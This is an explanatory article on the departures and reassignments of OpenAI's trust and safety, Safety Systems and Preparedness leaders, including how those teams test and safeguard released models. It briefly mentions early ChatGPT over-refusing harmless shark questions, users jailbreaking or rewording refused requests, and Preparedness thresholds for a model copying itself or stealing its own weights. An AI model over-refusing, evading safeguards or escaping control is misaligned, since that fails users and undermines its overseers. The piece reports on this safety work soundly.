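# Departures of OpenAI's trust and safety and Safety Systems leaders, 2023 to 2024

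## The safety work on released models and the people who led it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models behind it. Between July 2023 and November 2024, it changed the heads of all three teams that worked on the safety of models it had released or was about to release. Dave Willner left as head of trust and safety in July 2023, the company moved Aleksander Mądry off the Preparedness team a year later, and Lilian Weng stopped leading Safety Systems during 2024.

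All three worked on deployed-model safety, which means keeping a model that the public can use from causing harm. These harms range from fraud and harassment to help with building a biological weapon. People reach a released model through ChatGPT or through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said it did not give its most powerful models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone except its partner Microsoft. Every request therefore passed through computers where OpenAI could inspect it and, if necessary, refuse it.

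### How OpenAI makes a released model safer

The safety work on released models begins with written rules on what people may use them for. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire for the G7 governments, says that customers may not, for example, use ChatGPT for political campaigning or build tools that impersonate a candidate or a local government. The later work depends on these rules, because the people who train the model need to know which requests it should refuse and those who investigate accounts need to know what counts as a breach. By May 2024 the company was also using GPT-4 to help draft content policy and make moderation decisions. OpenAI (2024) said in an update for the AI Seoul Summit that this sped up the revision of the rules and spared human moderators some of the abusive material.

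A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. OpenAI filters out some material beforehand, such as hate speech, adult content and sites that mostly collect personal details. Filtering has limits, because the same paragraph on how a nerve agent works can help a medical student or a poisoner, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that most of its effective testing and safeguards come after this first phase. The main tool is post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This teaches it to refuse requests for, say, targeted political persuasion or a private person's details. These learned refusals can fail. Users write "jailbreaks", prompts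 that get around them, and in 2024 OpenAI still listed resistance to jailbreaks as a research problem.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it, partly through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts look at four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, risks from the model's use of other software, and the possibility that the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

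For the weapons test, red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon, though it made obscure public information easier to find and understand. The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at turning them into working attacks. They also found that it could draft convincing messages for tricking people when given background on a target. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center ran the self-copying test and found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at it.

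In response to the cyber findings, OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious hacking requests and expanded its monitoring. Testing before launch can therefore lead to fixes, provided there is time to make them. For GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, red teamers worked on successive snapshots over several months. OpenAI put their number at more than 70 that May and at more than 100 in its 2025 report, with 45 languages between them. It publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and sets out its safety tests and known risks. OpenAI's figures show the scale of the effort, but not how many of the weaknesses the testers found were gone by launch day.

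Once the model is public, OpenAI can screen its use with classifiers, which are programs, often small AI models themselves, that sort text or images into categories such as "violent" or "harmless". OpenAI can run one on a user's request, on the model's answer, or on both, which may catch what the trained refusals miss. It uses two checks for images of child sexual abuse. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn scans every image that users upload or the model generates to find abuse images not already known, and a second filter compares each upload's digital fingerprint with those of images known to the authorities and child-protection groups.

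A classifier usually evaluates one message at a time, so OpenAI's staff also monitor accounts for patterns across messages, such as fifty innocent-looking questions that together amount to a plan. They investigate suspicious patterns, check outside reports and act against the accounts involved. One such effort led to a joint disclosure with Microsoft about state-backed groups that had misused OpenAI's models. Monitoring is necessary because testing before launch is always incomplete. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "there are also limits to what anyone can learn in a lab". The company uses what its investigators learn to update its usage rules, training and filters.

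OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds safeguards to the start of this sequence, before customers have access to a model. These are sealed test environments during research and close monitoring while OpenAI's own staff use the model. In 2023 and 2024, the three teams focused mostly on the launch and what came after it.

### What each team was for

Trust and safety teams write the rules for how a product may be used, identify people who break them, and take action against them. The function comes from social media companies, as did Dave Willner, its first head at OpenAI. According to Stanford's *Dave Willner*, a short biography, he joined Facebook in 2008, wrote its first systematic content policies, later built a policy team at Airbnb, and was a consultant to OpenAI before becoming its head of trust and safety. Reuters (2023) dated the appointment to February 2022,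 nine months before ChatGPT's release.

Safety Systems assesses whether a particular model, with its safeguards, behaves well enough to release to the public. OpenAI formed the team after GPT-4's release to bring together its scattered safety work on deployed models. The team works on training, testing and filters. *Program Manager, Safety*, a 2026 OpenAI job listing, describes the team's work as evaluations, safeguards, red teaming and deployment decisions.

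OpenAI's Preparedness team, formed in October 2023, assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how close it is to being able to. That December, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring catastrophic risk and deciding what it may release. The framework graded four kinds of risk (cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own) as low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN weapons, "medium" meant real help to people who were already experts. "High" included help that would let someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a threat.

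The team was to grade each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. For the grade without safeguards, it also tested versions specially tuned for misuse, to find the worst the model could do. OpenAI could release the model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower. Preparedness measured the risks and wrote up the results, but it relied on Safety Systems and other teams for much of the work of reducing those risks.

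Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to make a virus spread more easily. Before release, the Preparedness team should have found out whether the model could give real help. Safety Systems should have trained the model to refuse and added a classifier as a backup. If the person keeps rewording the question for a week, trust and safety is responsible for dealing with it.

The divisions between these teams were never quite this clear, and they have changed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from a job listing that, by December 2025, the head of Preparedness was part of the Safety Systems organization. In 2026, during Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He still listed Safety Systems and Preparedness separately, alongside teams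 for alignment, the written specification of model behaviour, and investigations.

Two other groups come up often in accounts of departures from OpenAI, but neither ran released products. Superalignment, a research team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, studied how people could keep control of AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. AGI Readiness, a policy group under Miles Brundage, advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024.

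### Who held the three posts

The public record of these appointments is incomplete, and most detailed for the departures that made news. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) covered Willner's departure and the interim arrangement under Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Five months later, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a brief item based on The Information's coverage, reported that the company had given up its search for a successor.

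TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the heads of Safety Systems in order but dates the handover from Weng to Johannes Heidecke only to 2024. Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025) confirms that Heidecke held the title in April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) confirms his exit. The date Weng took the post is missing.

Preparedness has had the most heads, and the coverage of them is spread across several articles. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* recounts Mądry's reassignment, and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* covers the exit of the next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) reports the job advertisement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports the appointment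 that followed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers the latest change, but OpenAI disputes the headline and denies that it disbanded the team.

| Post | From | Holder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | February 2022 | Dave Willner | Reuters |
| Trust and safety | July 2023 | Mira Murati (interim) | Reuters |
| Trust and safety | December 2023 | Vacant | *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* |
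| Trust and safety | 2024 to late 2026 | Unknown | None |
| Safety Systems | Date unknown | Lilian Weng | TNW |
| Safety Systems | 2024, month unknown | Johannes Heidecke | TNW |
| Safety Systems | July 2026 | Saachi Jain (interim) | TNW |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Aleksander Mądry | TechCrunch |
| Preparedness | July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
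| Preparedness | About spring 2025 | Unknown | None |
| Preparedness | December 2025 | Vacant | Fortune |
| Preparedness | February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | The Decoder |
| Preparedness | End of July 2026 | No separate head named; subject leads report to Saachi Jain | TNW |

An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW in August 2026 that Jain was "our head of safety", without saying "interim". It is unclear whether the appointment had become permanent.

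The leadership of trust and safety after 2023 is also best described as unknown, because the function did not disappear. In 2026 OpenAI listed a job under the heading "Trust & Safety", *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations*, on a team that deals with abuse, fraud and misuse. In February 2026 it also advertised for a "Head of Trust & Safety Affairs", but this is not Willner's old post. The job is in Global Affairs, the department that deals with governments and the public, and concerns how the company presents its safety work.

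### Continuity and authority

A change of leader would matter if it caused a loss of continuity or authority, but a list of names cannot show whether it did.

Continuity means that when a leader changes, the work goes on, the team keeps its knowledge, and someone is still responsible for the task. A team may keep running a test after its head leaves even though nobody who remains can explain why the pass mark is set where it is. A team may also keep its staff and know-how but have no named person responsible for the result, which is how trust and safety looks from outside in 2026. Another OpenAI job listing, *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*, describes a team that handles the most urgent safety cases at all hours, so the work is clearly continuing, but its overall owner is hard to identify. Turnover alone is weak evidence of trouble, because a team with good records and a deputy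 who knows the job can lose its head with little disruption. A long gap between heads, or a successor who has to start from nothing, is a better sign of trouble.

Authority means the power to delay a release, stop it, or change it, for example by requiring another safeguard before launch. The head of a safety team does not automatically have this power. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal committee recommends safeguards and the company's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, so the head of a team can have considerable influence without a veto.

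Authority is also harder to see from outside than continuity, because companies announce appointments far more readily than they disclose who won an argument over a launch date. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. TNW pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not said who had the power to hold the model back.

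## Trust and safety: Dave Willner's exit and the abandoned search for a successor

Head of trust and safety was the first of the three posts to become vacant. Willner, its only known permanent holder, stayed for seventeen months.

### A career in content rules

Willner's first job at Facebook was helping users reset their passwords. He then joined its original team of moderators and began writing their rules. According to his Stanford biography, he left in 2013, advised startups and worked from 2015 to 2021 at Airbnb, where he also ran training and quality checks for the staff who handled trust problems. The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader* adds that he was once head of trust and safety at Otter, a childcare startup.

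Much of this work involved getting large numbers of people to classify material consistently, which is difficult. In *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, a talk at Harvard, Willner (2024) recalled a test at Facebook in which twelve full-time employees independently classified images of child sexual abuse. They had been doing the work for a year but agreed only about 40% of the time. When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to contractors in India, its rules required them to remove a list of specific things and anything else that was "sexually explicit". The contractors began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

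More detailed rules help with this up to a point, but a moderator who makes a thousand decisions a day cannot use a hundred-page manual. Willner put the practical limit at five or six pages. Whoever runs trust and safety also looks after two sets of rules, the working version and a much vaguer one for the public, which Willner called "basically like PR for what the actual rules are".

Social networks moderate what their users post, but at OpenAI Willner also had to deal with a product that wrote its own replies. The company had to decide what those replies should say, and a sensible rule could have silly results when used to train a model. When ChatGPT launched, it would not give people facts about sharks because OpenAI had trained it too strongly to avoid violence. Attacks were different too, because someone seeking banned content from a chatbot can argue with it over many messages until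 it produces the content, whereas a banned post on a social network has to get past a filter.

Willner and Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4, discussed the work in *GPT4*, a 2023 podcast episode from the Integrity Institute, a professional group for people in the field. They covered red teaming, jailbreaks and why "T&S" sometimes stands for "Tradeoffs and Sadness". Sahar Massachi, the group's co-founder, joined the conversation and wrote it up in the institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*. Massachi thought the job was recognizably the same as at a social media company. It involved weighing one harm against another, checking quality, and designing for users who try to get around the rules. Some of the work was urgent and practical. On the day OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E, for example, somebody had to make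 sure it did not produce pictures of penises.

### A dozen people and millions of users

The only available figure for the size of Willner's team is second-hand. Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026), a hostile summary of the findings in journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, puts the team at "barely a dozen people" when ChatGPT took off. Hao interviewed more than 250 people for the book, about 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees and executives. The figure probably leaves out contractors. The summary also mentions workers in Kenya whom OpenAI paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to moderate disturbing material.

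Willner's team at OpenAI had roughly a dozen people. In 2024 he estimated that covering a single language around the clock with human reviewers takes at least 21. His team could write rules, investigate the worst cases and supervise automated systems, but it could not have read more than a small fraction of what people typed into ChatGPT.

That had been less of a problem before November 2022, when most people who used OpenAI's models did so through another company's software or through DALL-E. ChatGPT brought in millions of users directly, and by Hao's account the company then launched new products faster than it could build the systems to monitor them. For example, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that safety staff had improved how ChatGPT refused abusive requests but struggled to build a tool that would automatically ban people who kept making them. The safety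 staff wanted to slow down, while the product side wanted to make the most of ChatGPT's success. Hao and Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees for the article, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*.

Without a tool to ban accounts, users can reword a request the model has refused and try again as often as they like.

Willner turned to automation to address the shortage of people. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 from August 2022, seven months before its release, and one of the first things he and some engineers tried was using it as a moderator. An ordinary classifier learns from tens of thousands of labelled examples, so every change to the rules means relabelling and retraining. With GPT-4 they could skip this by giving the model the written policy and an item to judge, and asking it to apply the policy. When Willner disagreed with the result, he could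 ask the model to explain it, find the policy wording that had caused the problem, change it and run the item again.

Within a week or two, GPT-4's decisions matched Willner's more than 90% of the time. Agreement with one expert is not quite the same as accuracy, and Facebook's 40% is a poor comparison because the people there were judging different material. But policy writers could now test a change of wording immediately instead of guessing how moderators would read it. The method was expensive, and Willner compared it to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store. In early 2023, a small team could not have relied on it to moderate all of ChatGPT's traffic.

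### The resignation

Willner announced his exit on LinkedIn on 20 or 21 July 2023 (press reports differ on the day). He wrote that since the launch of ChatGPT he had found it "more and more difficult to keep up my end of the bargain" (quoted in Bonk (2023), *OpenAI’s trust and safety lead is leaving the company*). The bargain seems to have been with his family. He wrote that OpenAI and his children were both in a "high-intensity phase". Anyone with young children and "a super intense job" would know the tension, he said, and recent months had convinced him that he would have to "prioritize one or the other".

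TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* reports that Willner planned to spend the summer teaching his children to swim and ride bikes, and then to help smaller companies and people early in their careers. He wrote that he decided to step down after attending TrustCon, a conference for trust and safety professionals. He called it "a pretty easy choice", though one that people in his position rarely explained in public, and he hoped his post would help make such choices normal.

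In the passages the press quoted, Willner did not criticize OpenAI's policies, products or leadership, but he did mention workload. He said the trouble began in the months after ChatGPT's launch, when a small team suddenly had an enormous number of users, so it is hard to separate his family reason for leaving from the conditions of the job.

The timing was awkward for OpenAI. A week earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, had begun investigating whether the company's collection of training data had violated consumers' rights and what harm ChatGPT might do by spreading false information. In the same week as Willner's post, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others signed voluntary commitments at the White House to invest in research on security and discrimination and in a watermarking system for identifying AI-generated content. According to The Decoder's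 *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meeting with the White House as the news came out.

TheWrap noted at the time that Willner's farewell did not mention the FTC. Apart from the dates, no evidence links the inquiry to his decision. OpenAI lost its head of trust and safety just as it was making new promises on the subject, and it had nobody ready to replace him.

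### The interim arrangement and the search

OpenAI had not yet responded to questions when NDTV ran an early version of the news. Later that Friday, a plan emerged for Murati to manage the team directly while OpenAI looked for a new head. Reuters reported that Willner would keep advising the company until the end of the year.

On paper, this was a reasonable way to preserve continuity. The team kept access to the man who had written its rules, and it now reported directly to one of the company's most senior executives, who may well have had more power to get things done than Willner did. But as chief technology officer, Murati was also responsible for getting products built. A separate head of trust and safety can argue with the person who wants to ship a product, but under the interim arrangement Murati held both roles, at least formally. OpenAI has not said how much of her time the team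 received or who ran it from day to day.

The company told The Verge that it wanted "a technically-skilled lead" to work on "systems that ensure the safe use and scalable growth of our technology". OpenAI was now describing an engineering post, with growth as one of its aims. This was somewhat different from Willner's background in writing policies and managing the people who enforced them.

One argument for the change was that if a model could read and apply a policy, the difficult part of the work would increasingly be building and checking the system that did so. Willner has made a similar argument, predicting that people would move from labelling individual items to overseeing the machines that label them. He also thought that better enforcement would lead to more fighting over what the rules should be, because the rules would finally have their intended effect. On that view, a company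 that automates moderation needs its policy writers at least as much as before.

By mid-August, less than four weeks after Willner left the top job, Lilian Weng was speaking for this work as head of Safety Systems. She gave an interview for Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?* (2023), which reported that OpenAI was using GPT-4 to enforce its content policies and suggesting that other platforms do the same.

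On 18 December 2023, The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (2023), by Woo and Palazzolo, broke the news that OpenAI had changed how it dealt with disinformation and offensive content and "appears to have quietly abandoned" its search for a new head of trust and safety, which had gone on for some months. Woo and Palazzolo placed that decision in the weeks since Altman's return as chief executive, which followed his dismissal by the board that November.

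OpenAI appears to have abandoned the search, but it made no known announcement of this, so the date is approximate and the reason can only be guessed. The company may have failed to find a suitable candidate, decided it no longer needed the post because Weng's team was already doing much of the technical work, or set the search aside during the upheaval of November. These explanations would reflect differently on the company, and the reporting does not establish which is right.

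### Did three teams replace it?

A simpler version of the news soon circulated. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, the company was replacing the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. The item cited an OpenAI blog post describing each team's purpose.

All three teams existed by the time the search for Willner's successor ended, so at most OpenAI moved trust and safety work into them, rather than creating them by splitting up his team. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in early July 2023, while Willner was still in his job. Weng was already running Safety Systems in August, four months before the report, and OpenAI formed Preparedness in October.

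Superalignment and Preparedness covered only some of the same subject matter as Willner's team, which, as Woo and Palazzolo described it, worked to keep hate speech, disinformation and similar material out of what ChatGPT and other products generated. Superalignment was a research group and could hardly have taken over dealing with spammers. Preparedness overlapped with Willner's team on persuasion, which was among the risks it graded, but it measured how persuasive a model could be rather than finding people who used one to run fake accounts. This overlap ended in April 2025, when OpenAI said it would stop testing models for persuasion before release and handle the risk by other means, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

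Of the three, only Safety Systems worked on products in use, so it plausibly took over the technical side of trust and safety. The report was therefore right that OpenAI had given up on a single head for the function, but wrong, or at least misleading, about what replaced that role.

In his Harvard talk, three months after the report, Willner said that regulators had concentrated too much on long-term questions and had "missed the boat a little bit" on immediate ones, such as openly available image models that can generate child abuse material. He was not talking about OpenAI, but the emphasis on the other two of the three safety teams, which deal mainly with catastrophes or with machines that do not yet exist, has a similar tilt.

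### Where the work went

Abuse investigation is the easiest of Willner's former tasks to trace after his exit. In January 2024, a month after the search ended, OpenAI (2024) published its plans for preventing abuse during that year's elections. In slides for the California State Senate that May, OpenAI (2024) listed safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy as the groups that would work together on this effort to "quickly investigate and address potential abuse". The list did not include trust and safety, although the old team had existed to handle this kind of problem.

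The investigators later appear under a different team name. A speaker's biography from OpenAI (2025) lists Jack Stubbs, a former Reuters journalist who leads work against scams and fraud, as part of an Intelligence and Investigations team. At an OpenAI event in June 2026, one of the company's investigators described the job as catching what the other systems had missed. The investigator specialized in covert influence operations, while colleagues handled child safety, scams, terrorism and violence. A team of about a dozen that also wrote rules and prepared for launches would have struggled to divide the work so finely. On this evidence, OpenAI's capacity to investigate abuse has probably grown since Willner left.

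Account enforcement also continued, though it is harder to say who led it. OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that automated tools check prompts, answers and uploaded files, and that the company also accepts reports from people. The usual response is a warning or a blocked answer. OpenAI may also stop a user from sharing the conversation, and in "a very limited set of circumstances" it bans the account. *Our commitment to community safety* adds that OpenAI may cut off people who try to use its tools to plan violence. Both pages attribute these decisions only to "we", without naming a team or its leader.

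The public record is even less clear about who was responsible for the usage rules. The "policy" group in the May 2024 slides may have been the people who decide what users are allowed to do or the people who talk to governments, since companies use the word for both. OpenAI's published accounts of its monitoring and election work do not identify who had the final say over the rules after December 2023, who kept the detailed working version that the public does not see, or when Murati's interim management ended. Somebody was certainly doing this work, because OpenAI went on revising and enforcing its policies.

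Willner kept working on content classification, first as a fellow at Stanford and later as a co-founder of Zentropi. The company makes a small language model for sorting content, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *David Willner*.

Willner's role effectively ended when he left OpenAI, and his duties went to several parts of the company. If an investigator in 2024 found a group of accounts using ChatGPT to write posts for invented people, in a way the rules did not clearly forbid, the company had to decide whether to change the rules, adjust its filters to catch the next group, and decide whether to ban the accounts in the meantime. Two years earlier, all of this was part of Willner's job. After his duties were divided, more specialists worked on these questions, but no publicly identified person was responsible for settling disagreements between them.

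## Preparedness: the reassignment of Aleksander Mądry and the heads who followed

OpenAI never publicly named a permanent successor to Willner. It named three heads of Preparedness in less than three years, and none stayed a full year. Their job was to find out, before a model was released to the public, whether it could help cause a catastrophe.

### What the team measured

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI meant its four risk categories to serve as tripwires and to be the smallest set that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. A model scored low if it gave people little they could not already get elsewhere, for example from a textbook, a search engine or a poor article. The criteria for the higher levels were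 more specific.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems and shows how to exploit them, without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all kinds of software, or invents and carries out new attacks from a broad goal |
| CBRN weapons | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
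| Persuasion | Matches ordinary human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person who can change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | Carries out varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented server | Does open-ended AI research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research entirely by itself |

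A high score in one category was enough to trigger restrictions, so a model that was too capable in biology would be restricted even if it was poor at hacking. OpenAI reasoned that these abilities would not all improve at the same rate and that each needed its own specialists. The team also had to look for dangers outside the four categories.

The score without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect a model from theft, since a thief could run it without the company's controls. With safeguards, a model had to score medium or lower to be released and high or lower to be developed further. If it scored critical, OpenAI had to stop making it more capable until safeguards brought the score down to high. The team was to repeat its tests during training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

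Under OpenAI's release rule, a high score before safeguards delayed a model's release only until the safeguards were good enough, and a medium score after safeguards was a pass. Some summaries get this wrong. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI would not release a model that scored high before safeguards or medium after them. OpenAI (2025) restated the rule in a February update for the Paris AI summit, so it was still in force seven months after Mądry's move.

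The scores still required a lot of judgment. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative", and its sample scorecard has an X in place of most of the percentages. A tester might find that a model's political articles changed more minds than human-written ones, but the framework gave no figure for when that counted as a high score. The head of Preparedness oversaw the evidence that others would use to make decisions.

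### How a model could go from high to medium

In OpenAI's example, the Preparedness team tests a newly trained model without safeguards and raises its persuasion risk score to high in its monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the staff committee that reviews such findings, accepts the evidence. OpenAI then cannot release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to medium, and it has to protect the model from anyone likely to steal it, probably including foreign disinformation groups.

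Preparedness asks other teams what would reduce the risk and puts together a list of safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse certain requests or letting only trusted customers use it. The SAG agrees, the company's leadership approves the plan, and the board does not overrule it. Preparedness then runs the same tests on the protected version, still trying to find the worst it can do. If this version's articles are about as persuasive as an ordinary opinion piece, it scores medium, and OpenAI can release the model if an outside auditor confirms the score.

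The original model may still be just as persuasive, but the safeguards have changed what users can get out of it. The medium score is therefore only as reliable as the safeguards. If users find a jailbreak a week after launch, the score may no longer be accurate, which is one reason the framework called for continued monitoring and testing.

Much of this work under the first two heads, Mądry and Candela, was preparation for models that did not exist yet. In the second version of the framework, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Mądry and Candela were building tests and procedures for a decision that OpenAI expected to face later, and this kind of work suffers when the people who understand it move on.

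### The July 2024 reassignment

Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had set up the team. In mid-July 2024, OpenAI told staff that he would take on a "bigger role within the research organization" and do fundamental work on reasoning, models' ability to work through a problem in steps. The Information broke the news and called him a onetime ally of Altman in its headline. A person who had seen the announcement told the publication that the new job did not appear nearly as prominent as the old one.

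Sources confirmed to CNBC that OpenAI had removed Mądry from his role and given him a job focused on reasoning (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety.

Altman responded on X on 23 July that Mądry was working on a very "important research project" and that Candela and Weng were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work". Reuters, citing The Information, also reported that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work.

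Both sides agree that Mądry left the post, stayed at OpenAI and moved to research. They differ on whether this was a promotion, and the public statements do not show whether he wanted to go. He did not immediately respond to Reuters. Altman's claim that the project was important is believable, since by April 2025 OpenAI was crediting advances in reasoning with letting it build and release better models more often than ever. But leading an important research project may still have given Mądry less say over safety than he had before. Kaur and Biswas described Candela and Weng as taking over "in the meanwhile", which makes the change sound temporary, but Mądry did not return to the post.

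Mądry may have been harder to replace than his title suggests. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites an anonymous former senior employee who recalled a time when Mądry was the only person at OpenAI who both worked mainly on safety and had any real power. This is one person's opinion, given nine months after the move, but it fits the framework, under which the head of Preparedness could measure, warn and recommend but could not block a release. If Mądry had unusual influence, it probably came from his standing in the company and with Altman, which he could not pass on with the job.

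People outside OpenAI had noticed the limits of the role when the team was new. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI risk, a user called leopold had encouraged readers to apply and praised Mądry's leadership. Someone replied asking whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its AGI research altogether. The commenter feared that if management wouldn't, the team could become "corporate 'safety-washing'".

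The daily work was probably less disrupted. The forum post had named "Tejal", presumably Patwardhan, among the team's early members, so the person running much of the work after July had been there almost from the start. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes her as a 2020 Harvard graduate. She would have known the tests and why the team had designed them that way, but she probably had less influence over OpenAI's leadership than a senior professor who had founded the team.

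Altman's stated reason, unifying the safety work, also made some organizational sense. Weng already led Safety Systems, which built many of the safeguards that Preparedness needed for its second score. Weng's involvement in both would bring the people who found dangers closer to the people who had to reduce them. It would also make the two groups less independent of each other, since Weng now shared responsibility for judging safeguards that came partly from Safety Systems.

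### The senators' letter

On 22 July 2024, less than a week after Mądry's reassignment, five US senators wrote to Altman. The group, four Democrats and an independent, included Schatz and Luján. They asked what OpenAI was doing to keep its public promises on safety, how it measured its progress, and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats, and requested answers by 13 August.

The letter had twelve questions, four of them with follow-ups, according to eDiscovery Today's *Senators Have Demanded OpenAI Discuss* (2024). The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, and about employee agreements that might have stopped workers from reporting risks to regulators. Several questions concerned released models, including how large a risk would have to become before OpenAI's monitoring was highly likely to catch it, and whether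 the company would publish assessments of the effects of models already in use. The senators also wanted documents on how OpenAI planned to meet its commitments to the Biden administration.

The letter came after the reassignment, so it cannot have been the cause. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* links the letter to whistleblower disclosures and to a Washington Post report of 12 July, in which employees warned that OpenAI had rushed safety testing on its latest model. The Post's report came out before the reassignment and could have contributed to it, but there is no evidence that it did.

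The timing was still bad for OpenAI, which had to answer detailed questions about how it tested and monitored its models just after replacing one of the people best placed to answer them. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage". BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI repeated the 20% promise, describing it as an allocation over multiple years, and said it would not enforce non-disparagement terms, which bar people from criticizing the company.

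### Candela's exit and ten months without a named head

Candela ran Preparedness for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on a team working on uses of AI in healthcare. He had first moved into management in 2009, had not contributed code for 11 years, and said he had grown increasingly disconnected from hands-on work. OpenAI said that he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework and would probably still work on preparedness "in some capacity".

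OpenAI did not announce a new head. A spokesperson said that the company had brought all safety governance under the SAG and that several teams now shared the preparedness work, covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Altman had talked about unifying that work nine months earlier.

The company published its second framework on 15 April, about three weeks after Candela changed jobs. It cut the tracked categories from four to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can speed up AI research. Nuclear and radiological threats moved to a list of subjects for further study, as did a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. The framework dropped testing for persuasion, as Goldman and Kahn had reported.

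OpenAI also replaced the four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do without safeguards. It could release a model with High abilities if the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This might often give the same result as the old rule, since the persuasion example shows that OpenAI had always been willing to release a dangerous model once it was well enough protected. But the old framework required a second score that outsiders could compare with the first, while the new one relies on a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient.

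Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". As an example, he cited the company's earlier promise to test versions of a model specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

The post had no publicly named holder until February 2026. When OpenAI advertised it in December 2025, with a base salary of up to $555,000, Fortune (2025) described Mądry as the previous head, although Candela had held the job after him. OpenAI had evidently decided that it needed a head, which is evidence against the idea that sharing the work had made one unnecessary.

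### Scandinaro and the August 2026 dispute

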